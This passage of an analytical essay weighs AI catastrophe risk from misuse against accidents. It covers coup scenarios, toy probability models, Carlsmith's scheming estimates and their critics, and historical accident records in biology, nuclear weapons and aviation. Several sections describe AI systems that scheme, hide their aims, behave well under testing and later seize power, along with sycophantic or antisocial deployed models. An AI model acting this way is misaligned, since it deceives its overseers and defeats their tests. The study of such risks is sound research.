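A few such leaders would be enough. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of people who took an online test of dark traits gave answers that would be concerning in anyone with significant influence over very powerful AI. If the leaders of ten companies were a random sample of those test-takers, the chance that at least one had given such answers would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. People who choose to take such a test may not be typical of the public. The essay also argues that powerful people are probably worse than average, because some of these traits make people keener to gain power and better at keeping it.

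Most people with troubling personality traits never attempt a coup, however, and colleagues, boards, courts and rival companies can all get in the way of those who do. Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. For instance, independent auditors could look for secret loyalties, and companies could share their strongest systems with several outside bodies so that no small group had sole access. But Forethought also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity. If so, a leader's sincere good intentions today are weak evidence of what they would do with much stronger AI.

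### Harm without a motive

Bostrom illustrated the third premise with a story in which neither the person nor the machine has a bad motive. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

The example shows that harm without malice is possible, but not that it is likely. Most faults make a machine useless or mildly harmful, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries another if the first attempt fails. Developers usually want to find and fix faults in their systems, while Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that attackers can ignore safety standards altogether. If an AI accident were like a random fault in a machine, these differences could outweigh the rarity of malice.

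A misaligned system might not fail at random, though. Kallenborn and Ackerman borrow an example from Bostrom's later work, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the last digit of pi has reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who might interfere. Such a system would look for weak points much as a human attacker does. This objection applies to very capable misaligned systems but not to simpler design errors, such as software that misreads a sensor. The strength of the third premise therefore depends largely on how hard it is to give a capable system the right goals.

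*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes a broader case against expecting accidents to dominate. It accepts that natural and accidental harms still exceed intentional ones, but notes that technology has already reduced deaths from infectious disease and hunger. It predicts that outcomes will depend more and more on what powerful agents want, in which case intentional harms would plausibly become the larger share. The agents of concern include misaligned AI systems with fanatical values as well as people. Since catastrophes from misaligned systems count as accidents, accidents could still outnumber misuse even if the forecast is right.

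### Whether an attacker needs an obedient system

The fourth premise fits someone who wants to use a superintelligence to rule the world, since they need it to follow orders and may be wrong about whether it will. Forethought describes plotters who unknowingly use deceptively misaligned AI systems, which hide their real aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that an attempted coup would make such an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If this is right, attempts at misuse raise the probability of an accident.

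Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a terrorist could ignore all advice on safe design and deliberately build a superintelligence with no safeguards. A terrorist who wanted only destruction would not need to control it afterwards. If it killed everyone, the terrorist would have succeeded, and the catastrophe would be misuse even though the system never obeyed an order.

Many attacks also don't require a superintelligence. Martin considers AI-enhanced cyberattacks and biological weapons the most dangerous near-term weapons because much of the work happens in software, they could do great damage, and they are becoming easier to acquire. A system could help with either by following instructions reliably, even if it couldn't take over anything itself. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) found in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that people were already using language models to write malware and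 automate fraud.

Weaker, obedient systems are a serious objection to the fourth premise at lower thresholds of catastrophe, and a growing one at the highest. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged in 2023 that an attack on humanity's survival would require expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, even one with state backing, but added that advances in AI might lower these barriers considerably.

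Success at preventing accidents could also make misuse easier. Developers are trying to build systems that reliably do what people ask. If they succeed, a stolen system would work reliably for the thief too. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal doesn't fit the fourth premise either, because the system disobeys the attacker and nothing happens. Failed attempts at misuse therefore move some probability to accidents and some to no catastrophe.

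### A model of developers and attackers

A simple numerical model shows how much this argument depends on the numbers used. All the figures are invented, and they refer to the same fixed period and threshold for catastrophe.

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through a design mistake. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If their failures always coincide, the chance is 1%.

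Developers' failures are probably partly correlated. Developers who use similar training methods could all make the same mistake about what the methods do, while differences in testing and caution would make their failures more independent. If half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share and half from problems of their own, the total risk is about 5.4%.

For misuse, the model needs the number of people with access to a dangerous system, the share who try to cause a catastrophe and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each person acts independently, the formula is:

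probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − share who try × chance of success)^(number of people with access)

When the result is small, multiplying the three inputs together gives nearly the same answer.

| People with access | Number | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected users | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% |
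| The public | 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| Senior insiders | 100 | 1% | 10% | 1 | 9.5% |

If developers' failures are independent, accidents are much more likely than misuse with 1,000 selected users (9.6% against 1%), and the two are almost equally likely with 100 million users (9.6% against 9.5%). If the failures coincide, the chance of an accident is only 1%, which is the same as the chance of misuse with 1,000 selected users and well below the 9.5% chance of misuse with 100 million.

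This change comes from the number of people with access, which is 100,000 times higher in the second row than in the first. The share who try is 10,000 times lower, so there are ten times as many attempts. The chance of success is the same in both rows. Malice can therefore be much rarer among the new users and still produce a larger total risk. Whether the risk from misuse then roughly equals the risk from accidents or far exceeds it depends on how closely developers' failures coincide.

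The evidence is weakest for the share of people who try. If that share were one in a billion, misuse by the public would have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it were one in 100,000, the chance would be 63%. What is known about the motives of would-be mass killers doesn't rule out either value, and the right value also depends on whether the catastrophe is extinction, a million deaths or a seizure of power.

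Assuming that the public would succeed as often as selected users also probably overstates the risk of misuse, because most members of the public have less skill, money and equipment. If only 0.01% of their attempts succeeded, the probability would fall from 9.5% back to 1%. AI might make up for some of these shortages, but probably not all. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain", in which an attacker combines an AI system with other resources, carries out the misuse and then causes harm in a way that others may be able to block. For example, someone with an AI-designed toxin still needs the ingredients and a way to spread it.

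Suppose an attack has four such steps, each with an 18% chance of success. The chance of completing all four is about 0.1%, as in the table. If AI guaranteed success at one step, that chance would rise to about 0.6%, and the chance of catastrophe from 100 attempts would rise from about 10% to 44%. The other three steps would still stop more than 99% of attackers.

Attackers' failures can coincide, just as developers' can. If every attack depends on a pathogen that turns out to be biologically impossible, 100 attempts are no more dangerous than one. If attackers' failures coincided completely, the probability for the public would be about 0.1%, however many people tried. It would be inconsistent to assume, without a reason, that only developers' failures coincide.

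Wider access also helps defenders. Anderljung and Hazell note that AI can find software flaws for people who want to repair them as well as for those who want to exploit them. The restrictions they discuss affect different inputs to the model. Checking customers' identities reduces the number of dangerous people with access, filtering a system's answers lowers their chance of success, and punishing offenders may reduce the share who try. Restrictions on access and answers also burden legitimate users, so Anderljung and Hazell recommend them mainly where the potential harm is large and other measures are insufficient.

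Such restrictions would do little about the senior insiders in the last row of the table. A hundred insiders, each with a 1% chance of trying and a 10% chance of success, produce as much risk as 100 million members of the public, and some of these insiders may run the identity checks and filters.

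## How likely a well-meant design is to fail

In the model of developers and attackers, each developer had an invented 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through a design mistake. No record of past failures can replace that figure, because defect rates for ordinary products describe designs that engineers have already tested on many similar cases. Writers on misalignment have therefore tried to derive a probability without such a record. Some count the possible results of training and ask what proportion are dangerous. Others split the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them.

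### Counting the goals that fit the training

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals by hand. The system is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly changes those numbers in whatever direction improves its score on a set of tasks. The score measures behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the same behaviour.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to "scheming", in which an AI system performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must want gold coins, something that almost always coincides with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, in any amount and at any time in the future. Whatever it wants, it has a reason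 to collect the coins now, provided that a good score helps it gain power later. The argument then runs:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can score well with a very wide range of goals.
3. There are therefore more possible high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because training might favour one kind of system over the other. For example, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids them all. Carlsmith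 admits that this is "not especially principled".

Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that an AI system would scheme if developers trained it on long real-world tasks with the standard methods of 2023. The estimate assumes that the system is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its own situation. A system that schemes may still fail or never find an opportunity to act.

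### The objection that networks would never learn

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network overfits when it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to answer new examples correctly, while an overfitting network can give almost any answers to them. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce an overfitting network.

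Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training data contained only 992 pairs. The number of functions that get those 992 right and give any of the possible sums for each of the other pairs has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, yet the network learned to solve problems that weren't in its training data. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than small ones.

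Bad networks are also fairly easy to find. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training instead found a nearby network that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of 50%. They think the hazy version applies the same principle to a vaguer set of "ways". They also doubt that training picks a separate goal for a system from a list, since a goal may be only shorthand for many learned habits. They put the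 probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone then draws a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the line is drawn, and the same is true of picking a goal at random.

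A commenter answered that almost any reasonable probability distribution over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless it includes very specific information that favours them. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. But evolution doesn't draw sequences at random, and legs turned out to be quite easy to select for. Nobody knows whether it is equally easy to select for AI that does not kill people.

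### What one counts

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that the parody fails because it counts functions, meaning complete tables of inputs and outputs, when it should count settings of the numbers inside a network, which are what training adjusts. Many settings can compute the same function, and simple functions have the most settings because they leave more of the network free to vary.

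Suppose a network consists of 1,000 bits, each either 0 or 1. If memorising the training examples takes 500 bits, the other 500 can have any values, so 2^500 networks memorise. If a general rule for addition takes only 100 bits, the other 900 are free, so 2^900 networks follow the rule. More functions memorise the examples than follow the rule, but 2^400 times as many networks follow the rule as memorise. Counting networks rather than functions correctly predicts that networks generalise.

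Byrnes thinks this better count still favours misaligned goals. Specifying the goal of being helpful takes up some of the bits, while a system needs none to specify whatever goal it happened to start with. But the argument applies only to a system that can already plan a long deception, and Byrnes accepts that counting gives negligible evidence of catastrophe if scheming isn't a realistic option for the system.

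Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Its developers had made the kind of mistake the counting argument predicts. But moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training runs fixed the problem, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the training.

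The general success of neural networks may be only weak evidence about whether they scheme. Suppose Bob played golf last week in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but it would be odd to conclude that he probably avoided the Chinese restaurants too. To infer that networks don't scheme from the fact that they generalise, we need a feature of training that both favours generalising and disfavours scheming. Belrose and Pope suggest some candidates. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it could escape.

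### Why most bridges stand

Most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would fall down, but new bridges almost never collapse on their opening day because engineers don't pick designs at random. Carlsmith makes the same point about cars, noting that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car.

A count of designs gives a probability only after we weight each design by how likely people are to choose it. Suppose 999,000 possible bridge designs would collapse and 1,000 would stand. If engineers chose at random, the odds of collapse would be 999:1, a probability of 99.9%. If their methods made each sound design a million times as likely to be chosen as each unsound one, the odds would be 999:1,000,000, a probability of about 0.1%, even though the count of designs is the same.

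Bridge builders had two advantages that AI developers may lack. They could watch thousands of bridges stand or fall before they had reliable rules, and they didn't have to guard against deception by the thing they were inspecting. A scheming AI behaves well during tests so that it can misbehave later. If it gets exactly the same score as an honest system, selecting by score doesn't change the odds of getting one rather than the other, however demanding the tests are.

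Training can still select against schemers if scheming makes a system perform worse. Before a system understands that it is being trained, a goal such as making paperclips lowers its score, so training pushes against that goal. Later, a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out that good performance serves its plans, and to keep checking whether the time has come to act. In Carlsmith's toy calculation, a network can do fewer than 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Training can also give a schemer a simpler goal, but this frees at most about a millionth of the network's capacity. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure. Either effect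 may be too small to matter.

Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is 250 times Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. Counting possible goals more carefully wouldn't close the gap, because the disagreement is about how strongly training selects against schemers. Settling that will take experiments on how networks learn. Until then, the count is a reason not to assume that a system has the intended goal just because it performs well, but it can't support a particular estimate.

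### Carlsmith's six premises

When an estimate is built from steps, critics can see which number they reject. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known example. It concerns systems that surpass the best humans at some powerful skill, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. The danger is that such systems seek power in ways their developers did not intend. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the running product.

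| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
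| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. An existential catastrophe here means a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity, so it doesn't require extinction. In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Fairly small increases in those figures would be enough to produce the new estimate. The product would be 10.2% if the third premise rose from 40% to 55%, the fourth from 65% to 75%, and the fifth from 40% to 50%.

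The third and fourth premises come closest to measuring the chance that a well-meant design fails. Their combined probability is 26%, assuming such systems are possible and people have strong reasons to build them. Carlsmith attributes part of this to competition between developers. The remaining premises concern whether a very costly failure becomes permanent. The table shows a 14% chance of a catastrophe causing at least $1 trillion in damage by 2070, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is nearly three times the chance of an existential catastrophe.

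The first premise is about technical progress, not the reliability of a design. Someone who is now certain that these systems will exist by 2070 can remove it, which raises the final figure from 5.1% to 7.9%. Carlsmith also treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if not all six premises are true. The estimate does not include misuse.

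### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Six steps at 80% each give 0.8^6, or 26%. Three steps at 80% give 0.8^3, or 51%. Someone who tends to answer "80%" to any plausible-sounding claim can roughly halve an estimate by splitting the same story into six steps instead of three. If each of the three larger steps combines two of the smaller ones, a consistent forecaster would give it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and three steps at 64% give 26% again.

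Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, divides it into three parts. First, people don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps will make almost anything look unlikely.

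The opposite error, the conjunction fallacy, is to forget that every step has to happen. Carlsmith points out that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide many necessary steps. A forecaster can't avoid both errors just by choosing how many steps to use.

Carlsmith checked the estimate in several ways. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Two more versions use the probability that each stage goes well and give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the figures consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises. Using low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

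Carlsmith also had two doubts based on the outside view. The scenario seemed like one very specific way for the future to go, and such specific predictions are usually wrong. Also, most of the people Carlsmith discussed it with were friends and colleagues already worried about AI. Both doubts lower the estimate, and Carlsmith had tried to allow for them in the original 5%.

### What uncertain inputs do to the result

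Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that multiplying single best guesses hides how widely the result can vary. Bates used a version of Carlsmith's steps to survey 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey had no 2070 deadline and assumed that advanced AI would be invented. For one step, respondents gave an average 62.5% chance that nobody would deliberately give the system a catastrophic task, which left a 37.5% chance that somebody would. Multiplying the average answers for all the steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

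Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, Bates picked a respondent's answer at random for every step, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. The geometric mean of all the results, an average less affected by very large values, was 1.6%.

The typical result falls so far because a high answer at one step can't make up for a low answer at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that product unchanged. The result is high only if the answer at every step is high.

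Suppose there are only two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and a forecaster thinks both values are equally likely.

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Three of the four products are below 10%, and their geometric mean is 9%. But their ordinary average is 25%, the same as the product of the two average inputs (50% × 50%). A forecaster betting on the catastrophe should use 25%, because the 81% case is as likely as each of the others. Bates says one could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. On this reasoning it doesn't. Most of the probability comes from a minority of very dangerous cases, and the uncertainty has not made a catastrophe less likely.

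Bates concludes that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which. This holds whichever average one prefers. In the survey, the most informative question about out-of-control AI was whether people could contain a system that was trying to gain power. The self-described experts were much more pessimistic about this than the whole group.

The simulations also assume that the steps are independent, and Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to this assumption. If the two steps in the table are always both low or both high, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Real steps are probably linked in this way, since whatever makes AI systems hard to align may also make them hard to contain. The spread of answers also reflects the opinions of people who follow the subject, and they could all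 be wrong in the same direction.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied with an estimate in five stages, which Harms then criticised at length. Each figure is the chance that humanity is safe at that stage, if it wasn't safe at an earlier one:

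- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents: 10%
- Ordinary training makes them aligned: 70%
- Better alignment methods solve the problem: 70%
- A near miss leads people to shut the systems down: 60%
- The systems are unable to defeat humanity: 20%

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers this alarmingly high. The blogger also gives an 8% chance of disaster from misuse, in which an AI system obeys people with terrible aims. That is about three times the estimate for misalignment.

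Harms argues that the estimate suffers from all three parts of the multiple stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog tried to avoid the first part by making every figure conditional on earlier failures, but this is hard to do well. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy and any method works 95% of the time, and a one-third chance that it is hard and any method works 20% of the time. Before anyone tries, each method has a 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the next method works falls to 28%. Using 28% instead of 70% for the third stage raises the final figure from 2.6% to 6.2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the estimate depends on whether the second 70% takes the first failure into account.

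Harms also lists routes that the stages leave out. Most systems might be aligned while one misaligned system threatens humanity with a weapon, or people might gradually give up control to keep pace with competitors. Another complaint is that the first stage's 10% includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. If a forecast is low partly because people may take drastic action, it is a poor reason for not taking that action.

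Multiplying probabilities can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival. The chance of surviving the century is then 0.99^100, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of extinction. An outcome tends to look unlikely when a forecaster breaks it into many necessary steps.

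### What good behaviour in present models shows

The largest disagreement was over the second stage. Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training a 70% chance of success, partly because existing models were friendly. In one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If this has produced helpful models so far, more of it may produce helpful superintelligent ones.

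Harms disputes the record, citing antisocial behaviour by Microsoft's Sydney and xAI's Grok, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users because developers had trained it on users' approval. Harms thinks that no existing model is aligned, and that the better-behaved ones looked friendly mainly because they were too weak to do serious harm. In conversation with Harms, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the models' lack of independent action explained more than their niceness did.

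Harms also thinks that human approval is the wrong target. If slaveholders had trained a model on their own ratings, it would have learned to defend slavery. This objection holds even when the training works perfectly, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the book's. A model that reproduces its trainers' moral errors could do great harm without any tendency to take power from them.

Models' good behaviour is evidence against the strict counting argument. If training picked at random from all the goals that fit the training data, there would be no particular reason to expect a model to be helpful in new situations, yet models follow many kinds of instruction that were absent from their training. How far this evidence applies to stronger systems depends on whether they behave well for the same reasons. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only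 the lies that people would detect. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so visible failures could become rarer even if alignment had not improved.

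## Accidents and deliberate harm in other dangerous technologies

Pathogens, nuclear weapons, airliners and toxic chemicals have all killed people by accident and on purpose, and their records are long enough to count the harm from both causes. These records can't give the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they show how much of the harm was accidental rather than deliberate, and how far that split depends on what one counts.

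### Biology

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 known incidents involving pathogens dangerous enough to serve as weapons. Six were deliberate or allegedly so: the use of disease by Rhodesia and South Africa in the late 1970s, tests on people in Iraq and North Korea, a failed attack in Tokyo, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Nearly all the rest were accidents or lapses in laboratories, such as needle pricks, torn suits, and missing samples.

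The deadliest well-documented accident happened in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged exhaust filter, and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again. Spores drifted over the neighbourhood for several hours. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, give 68 known deaths, while witnesses put the toll at about 105. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the accident only in 1992.

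An influenza epidemic in 1977 was far larger. The virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, although influenza normally changes from year to year, so it had probably been stored frozen in between. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, concluded that the epidemic was probably not natural but that several explanations remained open. The main ones are an escape from a laboratory and a trial of a vaccine whose virus had not been weakened enough. Either would be an accident, since nobody wanted an epidemic. Manheim and Lewis also list deliberate release as a possibility, though it fits poorly with what historians know of Soviet weapons research. Most cases were mild, and estimates of deaths vary widely, with one as high as 700,000.

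The SARS virus escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, after health workers had stopped the original outbreak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happened. In Singapore, a student caught SARS from samples of a different virus that were contaminated with it. In Taiwan, a scientist hurrying to catch a flight cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then travelled to a conference while infected. In Beijing, a student who did not work with SARS infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to five more people. The authorities quarantined more than 700 people, and the outbreak ended.

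Attackers have achieved much less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups and attracted almost no police attention, but its attempts to attack Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin both failed. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 found only one that killed anyone, the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Investigators attributed the letters to a US biodefence researcher who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory, so the attack depended on a government programme.

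Even the number of attacks depends on how an attack is defined. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, nearly four times as many in a shorter period.

Manheim and Lewis's list therefore has about ten times as many accidents as deliberate acts, but the death tolls are much closer if the 1977 influenza is left out. The other accidents killed roughly 80 to 115 people, depending on the toll for Sverdlovsk. The deliberate acts killed at least 87, almost all of them in an anthrax outbreak during the Rhodesian war. Recent analyses attribute that outbreak to a deliberate release, but some researchers still dispute this.

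A few other doubtful cases could determine whether accidents or deliberate harm killed more people. Dhawan and colleagues include a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, that killed about 300 people. Many investigators traced it to a laboratory, but it does not appear on Manheim and Lewis's list. Adding it makes the death toll from accidents clearly higher than the toll from deliberate harm, and adding the influenza makes it far higher.

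COVID-19 could matter more than all of these. The World Health Organization's advisers consider spread from animals the best-supported explanation of its origin, but say they can't exclude a laboratory accident without information they have not received. The organisation estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even a 10% probability of a laboratory accident would add about 1.5 million expected deaths to the total from accidents.

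Most laboratory accidents harm nobody. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied 1,058 people involved in exposures between 2016 and 2024, and 96.6% did not become infected. Few countries collect such data. Laboratories risk blame and lost funding if they report accidents, and states keep weapons programmes secret. An earlier review of the medical literature found only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 incidents. Failed attacks also stay hidden. Aum's biological work, for example, came to light only because police investigated its nerve gas attack. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that laboratory accidents are the most common kind of incident, but think it much less likely that these accidents are the most worrying kind.

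### Nuclear weapons

All deaths from nuclear attack resulted from two deliberate acts, the US bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year.

Nuclear weapons have been involved in accidents more often than they have been used deliberately. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons that happened between 1950 and 1980. Some killed people in crashes, fires and conventional explosions, but none caused a nuclear explosion. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons-safety official later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from detonating.

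False alarms are a separate danger. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on the live displays of the US warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If either side had launched, its leaders would have meant to kill millions of people, but only because they wrongly believed they were under attack. Such a war would be an accident under the rule that classifies a catastrophe by whether anyone wanted it.

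All the deaths so far, then, have come from deliberate use and none from accidents. But when most of the risk lies in one rare event, past deaths are very weak evidence about which cause is more dangerous. Suppose that the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 0.1% a year for 75 years, and that such a war would have killed 100 million people. The chance of avoiding one for the whole period would be 0.999^75, or about 93%, so we would expect to see no such war. Yet the expected number of deaths would be about 7 million, far more than died in 1945. These figures are invented, and the same reasoning applies to deliberate nuclear war, which has also not happened since 1945.

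### Airliners

Aviation has better records than any other field here, but the standard records leave out deliberate acts. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), for instance, excludes sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide from its definition of an accident. Calculating the share of deaths caused deliberately therefore requires combining separate counts.

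A 2022 Bloomberg analysis, carried by The Japan Times (2022), found four crashes since 2013 in which a pilot had probably or certainly brought the aircraft down on purpose, killing 554 people. *RFT 581*, a podcast episode about the same analysis, reports 1,745 deaths on Western-built jets from pilot error, mechanical failure and other causes. On these numbers, deliberate crashes by pilots caused 24% of the 2,299 deaths.

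The share depends a lot on how one counts doubtful cases. At the time, official investigators had blamed the pilot in only two of the four crashes, in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015, which together killed 183 people. The others were the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 and a China Eastern crash. If those two were accidents, the share falls to 8%. One could instead count all four crashes and add the bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt in 2015 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, which together killed 522 people. The share then rises to 38%, if the 1,745 excludes those two attacks, as accident counts usually do. The people who fired at flight 17 may have mistaken it for a military aircraft, in which case they intended to kill, but not those passengers.

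A later count, AirlineRatings' *800 Lives Lost*, has the same problem. Its total of about 800 deaths from pilot suicide between 2014 and 2025 holds only if investigators confirm that someone deliberately caused the 2025 Air India crash.

Pilots have not necessarily become more dangerous. According to Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides*, fatal airliner crashes fell from 226 in the 1970s to 49 in the 2010s, while air travel grew ninefold. Crashes per unit of travel therefore fell by almost 98%. Better engines, instruments and training prevent mechanical failures and mistakes, but they do much less to stop a competent pilot who wants to crash.

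If safety improvements prevent accidents but not deliberate harm, the share of deaths caused deliberately rises. Suppose that deliberate acts once caused 5 of every 100 deaths and accidents caused the other 95. If engineers and trainers cut accidental deaths to a fifth, from 95 to 19, and deliberate deaths stay at 5, the deliberate share rises from 5% to about 21%.

Four events are also too few to reveal a trend. If such crashes happen independently at a constant rate, a count of four is consistent with a true average of about one to ten in a period of that length. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Clear Pattern* describes a search of records from the 60 years to 2015 that found 13 murder-suicides by pilots of all kinds of aircraft. The researchers could not identify a pattern of motives that would help airlines spot dangerous pilots in advance.

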